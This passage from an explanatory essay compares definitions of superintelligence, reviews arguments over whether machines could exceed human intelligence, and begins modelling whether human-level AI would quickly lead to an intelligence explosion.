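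The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Wu cites, expects that AGI will blend smoothly into existing growth and that nobody will be able to find the turning point on a chart, even in hindsight. Brockman's more careful remarks are compatible with this. He suggested that in a couple of years people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with Astra (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim, like saying the first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked most of what phones do today. Historians may well agree with Brockman, but they will know what came next. A forecaster who gives a single year for AGI is putting one date on a change that could take a decade.

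## What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ over which human a machine has to match and at which tasks. Definitions of superintelligence differ over both points and over how far the machine has to surpass that human.

| Definition | Whom the machine must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | The cleverest person | Every intellectual activity | Far |
| Chalmers's AI+ (2010) | The most intelligent person | Intelligence overall | Any amount |
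| Chalmers's AI++ (2010) | The most intelligent person | Intelligence overall | At least as far as that person is beyond a mouse |
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Top level of the Morris grid (2023) | Every individual human | Most mental tasks | Any amount |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all human tasks | Reliably, and perhaps ten times faster |

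Bostrom's definition is close to Good's, but "virtually all" is looser than "every", so a machine could qualify even if it judged poetry poorly. His word "humans" is vague. It could mean any one person, the best person in each field, or people working together, and a machine might outperform any one person long before it outperformed people working together. The top level of the Morris grid is clearer about this but sets no minimum margin, so a machine that was only very slightly better than everyone at most mental tasks would qualify.

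Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison requires more than a ranking. A ranking can put the machine above the person and the person above the mouse, but it can't establish whether the two gaps are equal. That requires a scale with meaningful distances, like a thermometer's, and the Legg-Hutter score depends too much on the choice of reference machine to provide one. Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming some measure of intelligence exists.

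Games are an exception, because chess and Go players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99, so we can measure how far a program is ahead of the world champion. Nobody has a similar formula for history or management. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Two competent people always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can be greatly better at it than they are.

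### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains that this form is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, even if it is no faster than we are. Similarly, a chimpanzee presumably could not draft a contract even with a thousand years to think or a thousand other chimpanzees to help.

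Chalmers would not count the speed form. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. By his definitions, an average mind running at a million times human speed is only AI. This is a reasonable use of "intelligence", but it is awkward if we care about what the machine could achieve. Such a mind could fit about 450 years of study into four hours, as long as it could learn from books and didn't have to wait for experiments. It is hard to say whether an average person could match a great mathematician after 450 years of study.

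### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues gave the most demanding definition. To avoid arguing over whether many copies of an AI system are one thing or many, they compared the machine with groups of people instead of individuals. In their view, a superintelligence must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, each group working on a single problem for ten years with the technology, textbooks and other products of culture available in 2010. The machine must also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. It must do both on virtually every kind of task that people do.

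A group of that size is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation, but better coordinated than most real ones. Genewein and colleagues also let the humans organise themselves in whatever way works best, so if one brilliant person would do better alone than in a committee of thousands, the machine has to beat that person.

The human group starts with 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the group could use any technology, it could build a superintelligence and use that to do the task. No machine could outperform such a group, so nothing would count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge that the group could not build a superintelligence in ten years starting from 2010 technology.

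Fixing the comparison to the experts of 2010 gives later machines an advantage in tools and knowledge. Those experts would do badly at improving a large language model, for instance, partly because nobody had built one yet. A machine with today's tools would do better without necessarily being much more intelligent. This advantage will grow every year, so much of a machine's lead in 2050 could come from forty years of other people's inventions. A fixed standard is probably worth this drawback.

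Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which doesn't depend on a date. Under it, a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. They set this definition aside for two reasons. First, it could be much harder to meet, because people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might keep contributing long after the machine had far surpassed them. In chess, for example, teams of people and computers could still beat computers playing alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion. Second, the definition makes it easy to forget that people would still be needed to put the machine to uses they find worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its thinking.

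Nobody can test the chosen threshold directly, since that would mean hiring tens of thousands of experts and denying them everything invented since 2010. A partial substitute is to test the machine on problems that large research fields have worked on for a decade or more without solving. A machine that solved many of these within a year, in fields as different as medicine, engineering and economics, would be a good candidate for superintelligence. One success would not be enough, because the machine has to outperform the experts reliably.

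### Hard cases

A pocket calculator is far better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it fails every definition in the table. Still, whether a machine is better at "most tasks" depends on how we count tasks. If nine hundred of the thousand tasks on a list were sums, the calculator would beat all humans at most of them. A sensible list has to group similar tasks, and people will disagree about how.

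AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, does not count as superintelligence, for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues name it as an example of the narrow superhuman systems they mean to exclude.

The thousands of AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, are harder to classify. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades, so on this one task the agents may have beaten a group like the one Genewein and colleagues imagine. The comparison is loose, because probably far fewer than tens of thousands of mathematicians worked on the problem, and nobody coordinated them. The agents also resemble Bostrom's collective form in structure. But one proof is evidence only of mathematical ability, and all the definitions require much more breadth. Genewein and colleagues treat the result as something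 that today's AI can do at great expense.

A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could. If "humans" in Bostrom's definition means individuals, a company greatly exceeds them in many domains, though it plays chess no better than its best employee and usually makes decisions more slowly than any of them. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes existing companies. As quoted on the EA Forum, it requires a system to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, and existing companies are current cognitive systems. For Genewein and colleagues, a large company is roughly what the machine has to beat. A company of 2026 could still beat the experts of 2010 at some things, such as writing software, because it has AI tools that they lacked. If a company one day beat them at nearly everything, the tools would presumably be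 the main reason.

A million copies of a human-level system could be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if they worked together well. Copies have some advantages over employees. For example, once one copy has learned chemistry, its owner can start as many chemists as there are computers to run them. But "human-level" often means the level of the median person, and a million copies of a median person do not include a single expert. They may also share blind spots. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with only 60% for 101 such copies that all make the same errors.

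Suppose, more generously, that each copy is as good as an expert and works at human speed. Let 30,000 human experts need ten years for a project, x years of which consist of steps that must follow one another. A million copies are about 33 times as many workers, so the project takes them

x + (10 − x)/33 years

The copies can finish in one year, as the tenfold speed-up requires, only if no more than about 0.7 years of the ten years of work has to be done in sequence. If two years of it has to be, the copies take more than two years. So having many copies will often not be enough, and they would also have to think faster or find a better method.

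The definitions differ most in how they classify a system that matches experts in every field but surpasses them in none. Suppose there are a hundred fields and a person is an expert in one of them. The system is better than that person in the other 99 fields and equal in that one, and it does about as well against any other specialist. Definitions that refer only to "outperforming humans" leave it unclear whether this system qualifies, because it is better than each human at most tasks but not better than every human at any task.

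The system is an Expert AGI on the Morris grid, two levels below the top. Good would not call it ultraintelligent. Chalmers could call it AI+ if intelligence is something like a total over all fields, since no person comes close to its total. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI. The system also may not stay at the expert level. A single mind with expert knowledge of chemistry, law and programming could notice connections that specialists miss, and would then be above the human level at anything that depends on combining fields.

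### What a superintelligence still could not do

Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, partly because of physical limits. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to get halfway round the Earth. To a mind running at a million times human speed, that would feel like more than 18 hours, so a very fast mind would have to be physically small or tolerate long delays between its parts.

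Computing also uses energy. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine running on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Bostrom's highest estimate for the brain was 10¹⁷ operations a second, far below that limit. Other physical laws limit how fast matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space. Chalmers accepts that limits like these would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, because nothing can keep doubling in speed forever on finite energy.

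Computational complexity is the study of how much work problems require. Suppose the only way to open a lock with n switches is to try every setting, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. A computer that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Intelligence helps if the problem has a shortcut, and for many important problems, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain puzzles have no large shortcut. These limits also apply mostly to the worst case, and good approximations are often easy to find. A delivery company, for example, can use a good route that isn't the best possible one.

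Logic sets limits that no superintelligence running on a computer could get round. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If someone wrote such a program, you could write a second one that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough to include arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove.

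Missing information is probably a bigger obstacle in practice. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so even a perfect detective with twenty answers cannot reliably find one culprit among two million equally likely suspects. Measurements also have limited precision, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, making the instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Even AIXI has to learn from observation, and the theory behind it puts a limit on how efficiently any system can use its data.

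Experiments take time too. To find out whether patients survive for five years after a treatment, doctors have to wait five years, unless someone can simulate the human body accurately enough or find an early sign that predicts survival. Genewein and colleagues list the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as hard to simulate. Building a factory also takes time, however good the plans are. These delays are a problem for their threshold, because a superintelligence could not be ten times faster at a task that consists mostly of waiting. Either such tasks are among the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows, or the factor of ten applies only to the thinking.

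Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. For example, no known law forbids a cure for ageing, but one may still be impossible to find.

### Looser uses of the word

In public debate, people use "superintelligence" much more loosely. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He means a lot smarter, but nobody has a scale of general intelligence that would make "1000x" measurable.

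Loose usage can also distort forecasts. Live Science reported that 2,778 AI researchers thought there was a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2047. That date was for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. Such machines might reach the top level of the Morris grid, so the mistake is understandable, but they could still be far below the threshold of Genewein and colleagues. Swapping one term for another can move a forecast by decades. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI.

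The US government now uses the loosest definition. President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Trump explained that "it's not artificial, it's super". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which is the existing legal definition of AI. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set, so it includes ordinary spam filters as well as AlphaGo.

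The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order also applies the new term to the past. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the fact sheet mentions the previous administration's "SI policies", which a future historian could mistake for policies on superintelligence. Agencies have used the new term inconsistently. Giella found that the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects on its list had "AI" in their names.

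Lawyers now have to work with two terms. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that statutes, state laws and contracts may keep using "AI" while federal agencies write "SI", and that the two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "AI".

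Unclear definitions cause more trouble in the political debate. In November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". A few weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Trump was using the term as his name for all AI, whereas Sanders presumably meant machines far more capable than people, so a voter could agree with both by supporting AI such as spam filters and opposing a machine that outperforms whole research fields. Representative Ted Lieu of California has guaranteed that, from 2027, Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached superintelligence or come close to it, but Congress would still have to decide which definition of superintelligence to use.

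## Whether machines could exceed human intelligence at all

Definitions of superintelligence would describe nothing real if no machine could get past the human level, and some philosophers and scientists think none can. Chalmers made the most careful case that machines could. He attached rough dates to his premises, but without them the first part of his argument comes to this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and a machine could reproduce the workings that make it intelligent.
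2. There is at least one route by which people could build a machine with human-level intelligence.
3. People could extend at least one such route to build machines that are more intelligent still.
4. Nothing makes the human level a ceiling.

Anyone who thinks superhuman machines are impossible has to reject at least one of these claims. The last two overlap, because if people can extend a method past the human level, there is no ceiling there, but critics doubt them for different reasons. Showing that machines could go far above the human level, and not just slightly above it, takes a further argument.

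### The brain as a physical system

Chalmers thinks the brain is a machine because every other organ seems to be one. He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Brain injuries support this view because they can remove particular abilities, as Molaison's surgery removed his ability to form new memories. If the brain is a machine in this sense, a detailed enough simulation of its physical processes should behave roughly as the brain does.

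One way to deny that machines could exceed human intelligence is to hold, as Descartes did, that a nonphysical part of the mind affects what the brain does. Chalmers is more sympathetic to this idea than most scientists because he suspects that consciousness is something beyond the physical. But he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical changes how people behave, and he thinks engineers might be able to imitate its effects even if something did. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

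In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas raised a more technical objection, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a machine proves theorems by following F, a set of rules. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, the machine can never prove G, so G is true, and a person who follows this reasoning can see that it is. The same argument applies to any machine that proves theorems by consistent rules, so Lucas concluded that no machine can equal a human mind.

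The weak point is the condition that F is consistent. The person sees only that if the rules never lead to a contradiction, then G is true, and a machine can normally prove that too. To know that G is true, the person would also have to know that the rules are consistent. We can be fairly confident of this for the ordinary rules of arithmetic. But nobody could check it for rules complicated enough to produce everything a brain does, and those rules might well be inconsistent, since people often contradict themselves.

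In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing had already answered a version of the objection based on his own theorem about computers. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are some questions that it must either get wrong or never answer, such as whether another machine of a certain design will ever answer "yes" to anything. Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He granted that we feel superior when a machine answers wrongly, but thought we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased about it. He also argued that a person could outdo only one machine at a time this way, not all machines at once, since another machine might answer the same question correctly.

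The physicist Roger Penrose also thought that no computer program could reproduce human thinking, and suggested that the brain relies on special quantum processes. Chalmers replies that these processes would still be part of nature, so engineers could in principle build a machine that uses them. If Penrose is right, human-level AI may require something other than ordinary computer chips.

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never create anything with more than ordinary computing power, and that superintelligence would need more. Chalmers pointed out that the range of intelligence from mice to Einstein may lie within what ordinary computers can do. Nothing suggests that Einstein was near the limit of their abilities.

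In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. In many complex systems, tiny differences grow. Turing gave the example that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A simulated brain would contain many errors larger than that, so its thoughts would soon differ from the original's.

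This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever predict exactly what a particular person will do, but the argument that machine intelligence is possible doesn't depend on such predictions. A weather simulation cannot give the right temperature for a day three months away, but it still produces realistic storms. Similarly, a simulated brain could think as well as the original even if their thoughts diverged. Landgrebe and Smith might reply that any workable approximation would leave out whatever makes the brain intelligent. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the difficulty of exact prediction.

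Turing considered the related objection that the nervous system varies continuously, while a digital computer jumps between separate states. He accepted the difference, but thought that someone who could only ask questions couldn't use it to tell a computer from a person. A machine also doesn't have to copy a brain to be intelligent. AlphaGo mastered Go without simulating a brain, so even a proof that nobody can simulate one would rule out only one route to human-level AI.

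### Routes to the human level

Chalmers relies mainly on that route, which he calls emulation. It means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Emulation is very attractive because it needs little theory. People could copy the parts of a brain without understanding how they produce intelligence, then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy.

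Evolution is another possible route. It produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce intelligence much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Octopuses are better evidence, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would be here to notice whether they had or not. Chalmers thought the problem serious enough to give evolution only a supporting role. But luck matters less if the question is only what is possible, because evolution did produce an arrangement of matter that thinks, and engineers can study that arrangement without needing the same luck.

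Chalmers also listed machine learning, in which people build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system acquires its abilities from its environment. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Since then, learning has produced systems that match or beat people on many tests, so there is now far more direct evidence for this route than for emulation or artificial evolution.

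Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that people do not think by following explicit rules. An experienced driver, for instance, brakes at the right moment without consulting a rule about stopping distances. This was a serious objection to the AI of the time, which consisted largely of rules written by programmers. It is a much weaker objection to neural networks, because nobody writes the rules they follow. Chalmers notes that, on Dreyfus's view, the brain could still be a mechanical system roughly like a neural network.

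Other critics think intelligence depends on having a body or living in a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers can supply both, by putting the machine in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain. This would take more resources, but the argument would otherwise be the same. Language models have also become quite capable without bodies, though they learned from the writing of people who had them.

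In 1980, John Searle objected that a machine could do everything right and still not understand anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back suitable answers. They think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man does not understand a word. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats his related point that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. A simulated kidney does not filter blood, and a simulated storm does not make the computer wet.

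Even if Searle is right, the room still gives good answers. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. If the room answered questions in every field better than any expert, it would have superhuman abilities whether or not anything in it understood the questions. The comparison with a simulated storm, which leaves the computer dry, is also misleading for intellectual work, because a simulated calculator really adds and a proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof.

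Searle's claim would affect performance only if some tasks required understanding in his sense. Machines would then keep failing at those tasks, and tests could show this. Turing had also suggested testing for understanding, in reply to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from emotions it felt. Turing imagined asking whoever wrote "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. Examiners already used such questions to check whether students had understood something or merely memorised it, and Turing thought Jefferson would probably accept the same test for a machine. Language models can now answer such questions easily, but people still disagree about whether they understand the poem.

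### The claim that learning is intractable

Searle's objection concerns what a finished machine would lack. More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that nobody could create a human-like machine by training it on data, because this would take an astronomical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data consist of situations paired with things that people do in them. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Formally, the program A must satisfy

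Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, which takes up to n bits to describe.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is the number of them.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s.
- ε(n) is the margin over chance. It can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some power of n, such as 1/n².

Suppose each situation takes 100 bits to describe and has two possible behaviours, only one of which is human. With a margin of 1/n², the program would have to be right only 50.01% of the time. Ingenia is also allowed to fail on most attempts.

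The proof that even this is too hard uses a problem studied by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. You receive examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and you must work out which of two cases holds. Either a short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to a huge class of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient solution exists, although nobody has proved it.

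If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could give it Hirahara's examples, let it produce some programs, and test them on new examples. Any program that clearly beat chance would show that a perfect one exists, and if every program failed after enough attempts, you could be almost certain that no perfect program exists. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so it cannot exist if that problem has no efficient solution.

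Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human only because nobody has tested them hard enough. They grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-level intelligence exists in principle. They deny only that anyone could find it by learning in a realistic amount of time.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Hirahara's examples can come from almost any source, whereas Ingenia's are supposed to come from human behaviour. At most, the proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every source, which leaves open whether an efficient method could learn from human behaviour.

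Guerzhoy shows that the proof's mathematics would be the same if you replaced human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. If the proof worked, it would therefore also rule out any machine feasibly learning to classify those photographs, which neural networks were doing well by 2012. You could even prove that no machine can learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. The mistake resembles the one in the no-free-lunch objection to general intelligence, since both ignore how much structure real data have. For example, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess.

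Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, for instance, no machine without the key can predict the result. But no person without the key could either, so the example doesn't show a human ability that machines lack. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads. They often need pen and paper, and if the data included their written working, the learning problem might become much easier.

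Children are another reason to doubt the conclusion. A child can learn to behave in recognisably human ways within a few years, from data much messier than Ingenia's, because the child starts with a brain that suits the task. Machines can also have helpful starting points, which researchers call inductive biases. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved that the right ones exist for general intelligence, or that human behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open in theory. In practice, language models predict what people will write far better than chance, which is some evidence that human behaviour can be learned. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that success in simple situations does not carry over to complex ones.

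The proof is also about imitating people, which a superhuman machine doesn't have to do. AlphaGo would have played worse if it had always chosen the move a person would.

### Extending a method past the human level

A method that reaches the human level may not go any further. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that better sex would not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because making a simulated brain more accurate only makes it more like the original. Emulation could still help people exceed the human level indirectly, since they could run the simulated brain on faster hardware, run many copies together, or modify it to see what improves its thinking.

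Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce systems that are more intelligent. He expects machine learning to be extendible, because after building a human-level system, engineers could improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. He expects the same of artificial evolution and ordinary programming, since nearly every program written so far could be improved in some way.

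Language models begin by learning to predict human writing, but this need not limit them to about the human level, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientist can copy a measurement from an instrument into a paper, while a reader who wanted to predict the number would have to understand the physics. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which needs no human answers to copy. Go programs trained partly in this way became much stronger than the best human players.

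### Whether the human level is a ceiling

Even an extendible method might have a limit, and that limit might be close to human intelligence. Chalmers thinks this would be a surprising coincidence, because it would mean evolution had only recently come close to the highest intelligence possible. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who was sceptical of Chalmers's larger conclusion, agreed that the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum possible. On an evolutionary timescale, people built civilisations soon after they became able to, so we are probably not far above that minimum.

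Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can avoid. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on very little power and grow from a single cell, while a computer can fill a warehouse and use as much electricity as a city. Bengio's "wall" of growing complexity might still exist, but it would have to be very close to the human level to keep machines from surpassing us. Chalmers considers whether higher intelligence might be possible but unreachable through a series of small improvements to a system like us. He thinks this unlikely because there are so many ways to change a design, and designers can also jump to a promising design that is quite different from the last one.

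A machine that reasoned no better than a person would still have some advantages. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow as computers improve. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what each one adds.

| Advantage | What it allows | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Faster |
| Fast processing | Taking more steps a second, or following more lines of thought at once | Faster, and possibly better |
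| Large memory | Keeping far more in mind and memorising much of the internet | Possibly better |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | Faster |
| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring copies that keep everything the original learned | More workers |
| Shared experience | Letting every copy learn from what happens to the others | Possibly better |

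Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but he admits that enough extra speed would be hard to tell apart from extra intelligence. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be many levels beyond us.

More memory can make a system better as well as faster, because some tasks are impossible without enough of it. Most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, however long they take, but can do it on paper. A machine that could hold a country's entire tax law in memory might find contradictions that no lawyer would, since no lawyer can think about all of it at once.

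Shared experience could help in a similar way. A doctor may see only a few cases of a rare disease in a career, but copies of a medical system could see thousands and pool the results. If the copies are similar enough, engineers can average the changes to their weights calculated from each one's experience, so that they all learn together. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that records of other people's actions are not always enough to learn from. Suppose doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients. A system that saw the prescriptions and the deaths, but not the reasons for the prescriptions, might conclude that the drug is poisonous.

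Being digital also has drawbacks. Analogue hardware could in principle use less energy, and digital machines have to convert signals to interact with the physical world. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whose view Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks the slowness of human communication is partly an advantage. Because we can take in and pass on so little information, we have to form deep models of the world and compress them into concepts. A machine that can read a whole library may not need such concepts, and so may never learn to form them.

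### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, has a related worry about current AI systems. He suggests that a system trained mainly on human writing may be able to absorb and recombine the concepts people have already put into words, but unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. If it exists, a single system might be superhuman in speed and memory but otherwise remain at about the human level, although they think large groups of such systems could still become superintelligent.

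Ada Lovelace made a similar objection in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what they were taught. His question also applies here, because people get nearly all their concepts from other people too.

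Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Isaac Newton. It would have no calculus and no theory of universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

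They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1660 could have done it either, even with centuries in a library. Getting from Newton's laws to general relativity took over two hundred years, many scientists and many measurements. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step that people took. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies were already in print, so the testers could ask the model to explain both with a single theory and see whether it produced something like Newton's.

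A success would be strong evidence against the barrier, especially if the theory also predicted measurements that were not in the training text. The testers would have to check that no later knowledge had leaked into that text, for instance through a modern editor's footnotes, and that their questions did not hint at the answer. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1660 than today's models learn from, and the model might have had too little training text. The barrier would become more plausible if models of many sizes kept failing at such tasks in several sciences while doing well at tasks that only required combining old ideas.

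A definition of "new concept" would also help, because most concepts look like combinations of older ones in hindsight. Newton's theory of gravity brought together the fall of an apple and the motion of the Moon, and a determined sceptic could call that recombination. Recent AI proofs in mathematics raise the same difficulty, since a proof can solve a famous problem without introducing any new concepts.

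Lerchner's philosophical argument for the barrier is not very convincing. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that nothing in physics makes a particular voltage a 0 or a 1, so a conscious being has to decide which physical states count as which symbols. He concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness but cannot have it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the argument and stresses that it is mainly about machine consciousness. To establish a limit on what machines can do, Lerchner also needs to show that only a conscious being can discover new concepts. But a program might make better predictions by grouping its measurements in a way nobody had thought of. The grouping would be useful even if it meant nothing to the program and people had to name it.

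The barrier would apply only to systems that learn mainly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues suggest that machines could get past it by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them through experiments, roughly as people did. This would be possible, but it could be slow because experiments take time.

### Possibility without a date

If all four premises are true, machines could exceed human intelligence. The argument does not show that they ever will, or when. A workable method could remain undiscovered for a thousand years, or people could find it and decide not to use it. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was probably possible, but wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

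## Whether human-level machines would quickly lead to superintelligence

I. J. Good thought that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, so he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Chalmers argued that a much smaller lead might be enough to start the process. If people built a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it should be better than they are at designing machines. It could then build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, which could do the same in turn. After 25 generations, the newest machine would be nearly eleven times as intelligent as people, assuming intelligence could be measured on a scale where such ratios are meaningful. Chalmers thought that, if nothing prevented it, machines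 far more intelligent than people would follow within decades of the first to surpass us.

The answer depends almost entirely on whether each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If it doesn't, every machine might build a better one without the series getting very far. Suppose the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. Improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than people. Good gave a reason to think that improvement would continue, but no reason to think the total gain would be large.

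The premise also combines a claim about the designer's ability with a claim about the task's difficulty. A more intelligent machine may well do more good research in a year, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find than the earlier ones. A machine that is twice as good at research makes no faster progress on problems that are twice as hard. We need a model that treats the two effects separately to find out which is larger.

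### A growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much with it. Let E be the amount of research effort. Economists often model research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

- c is a constant that sets the starting speed.
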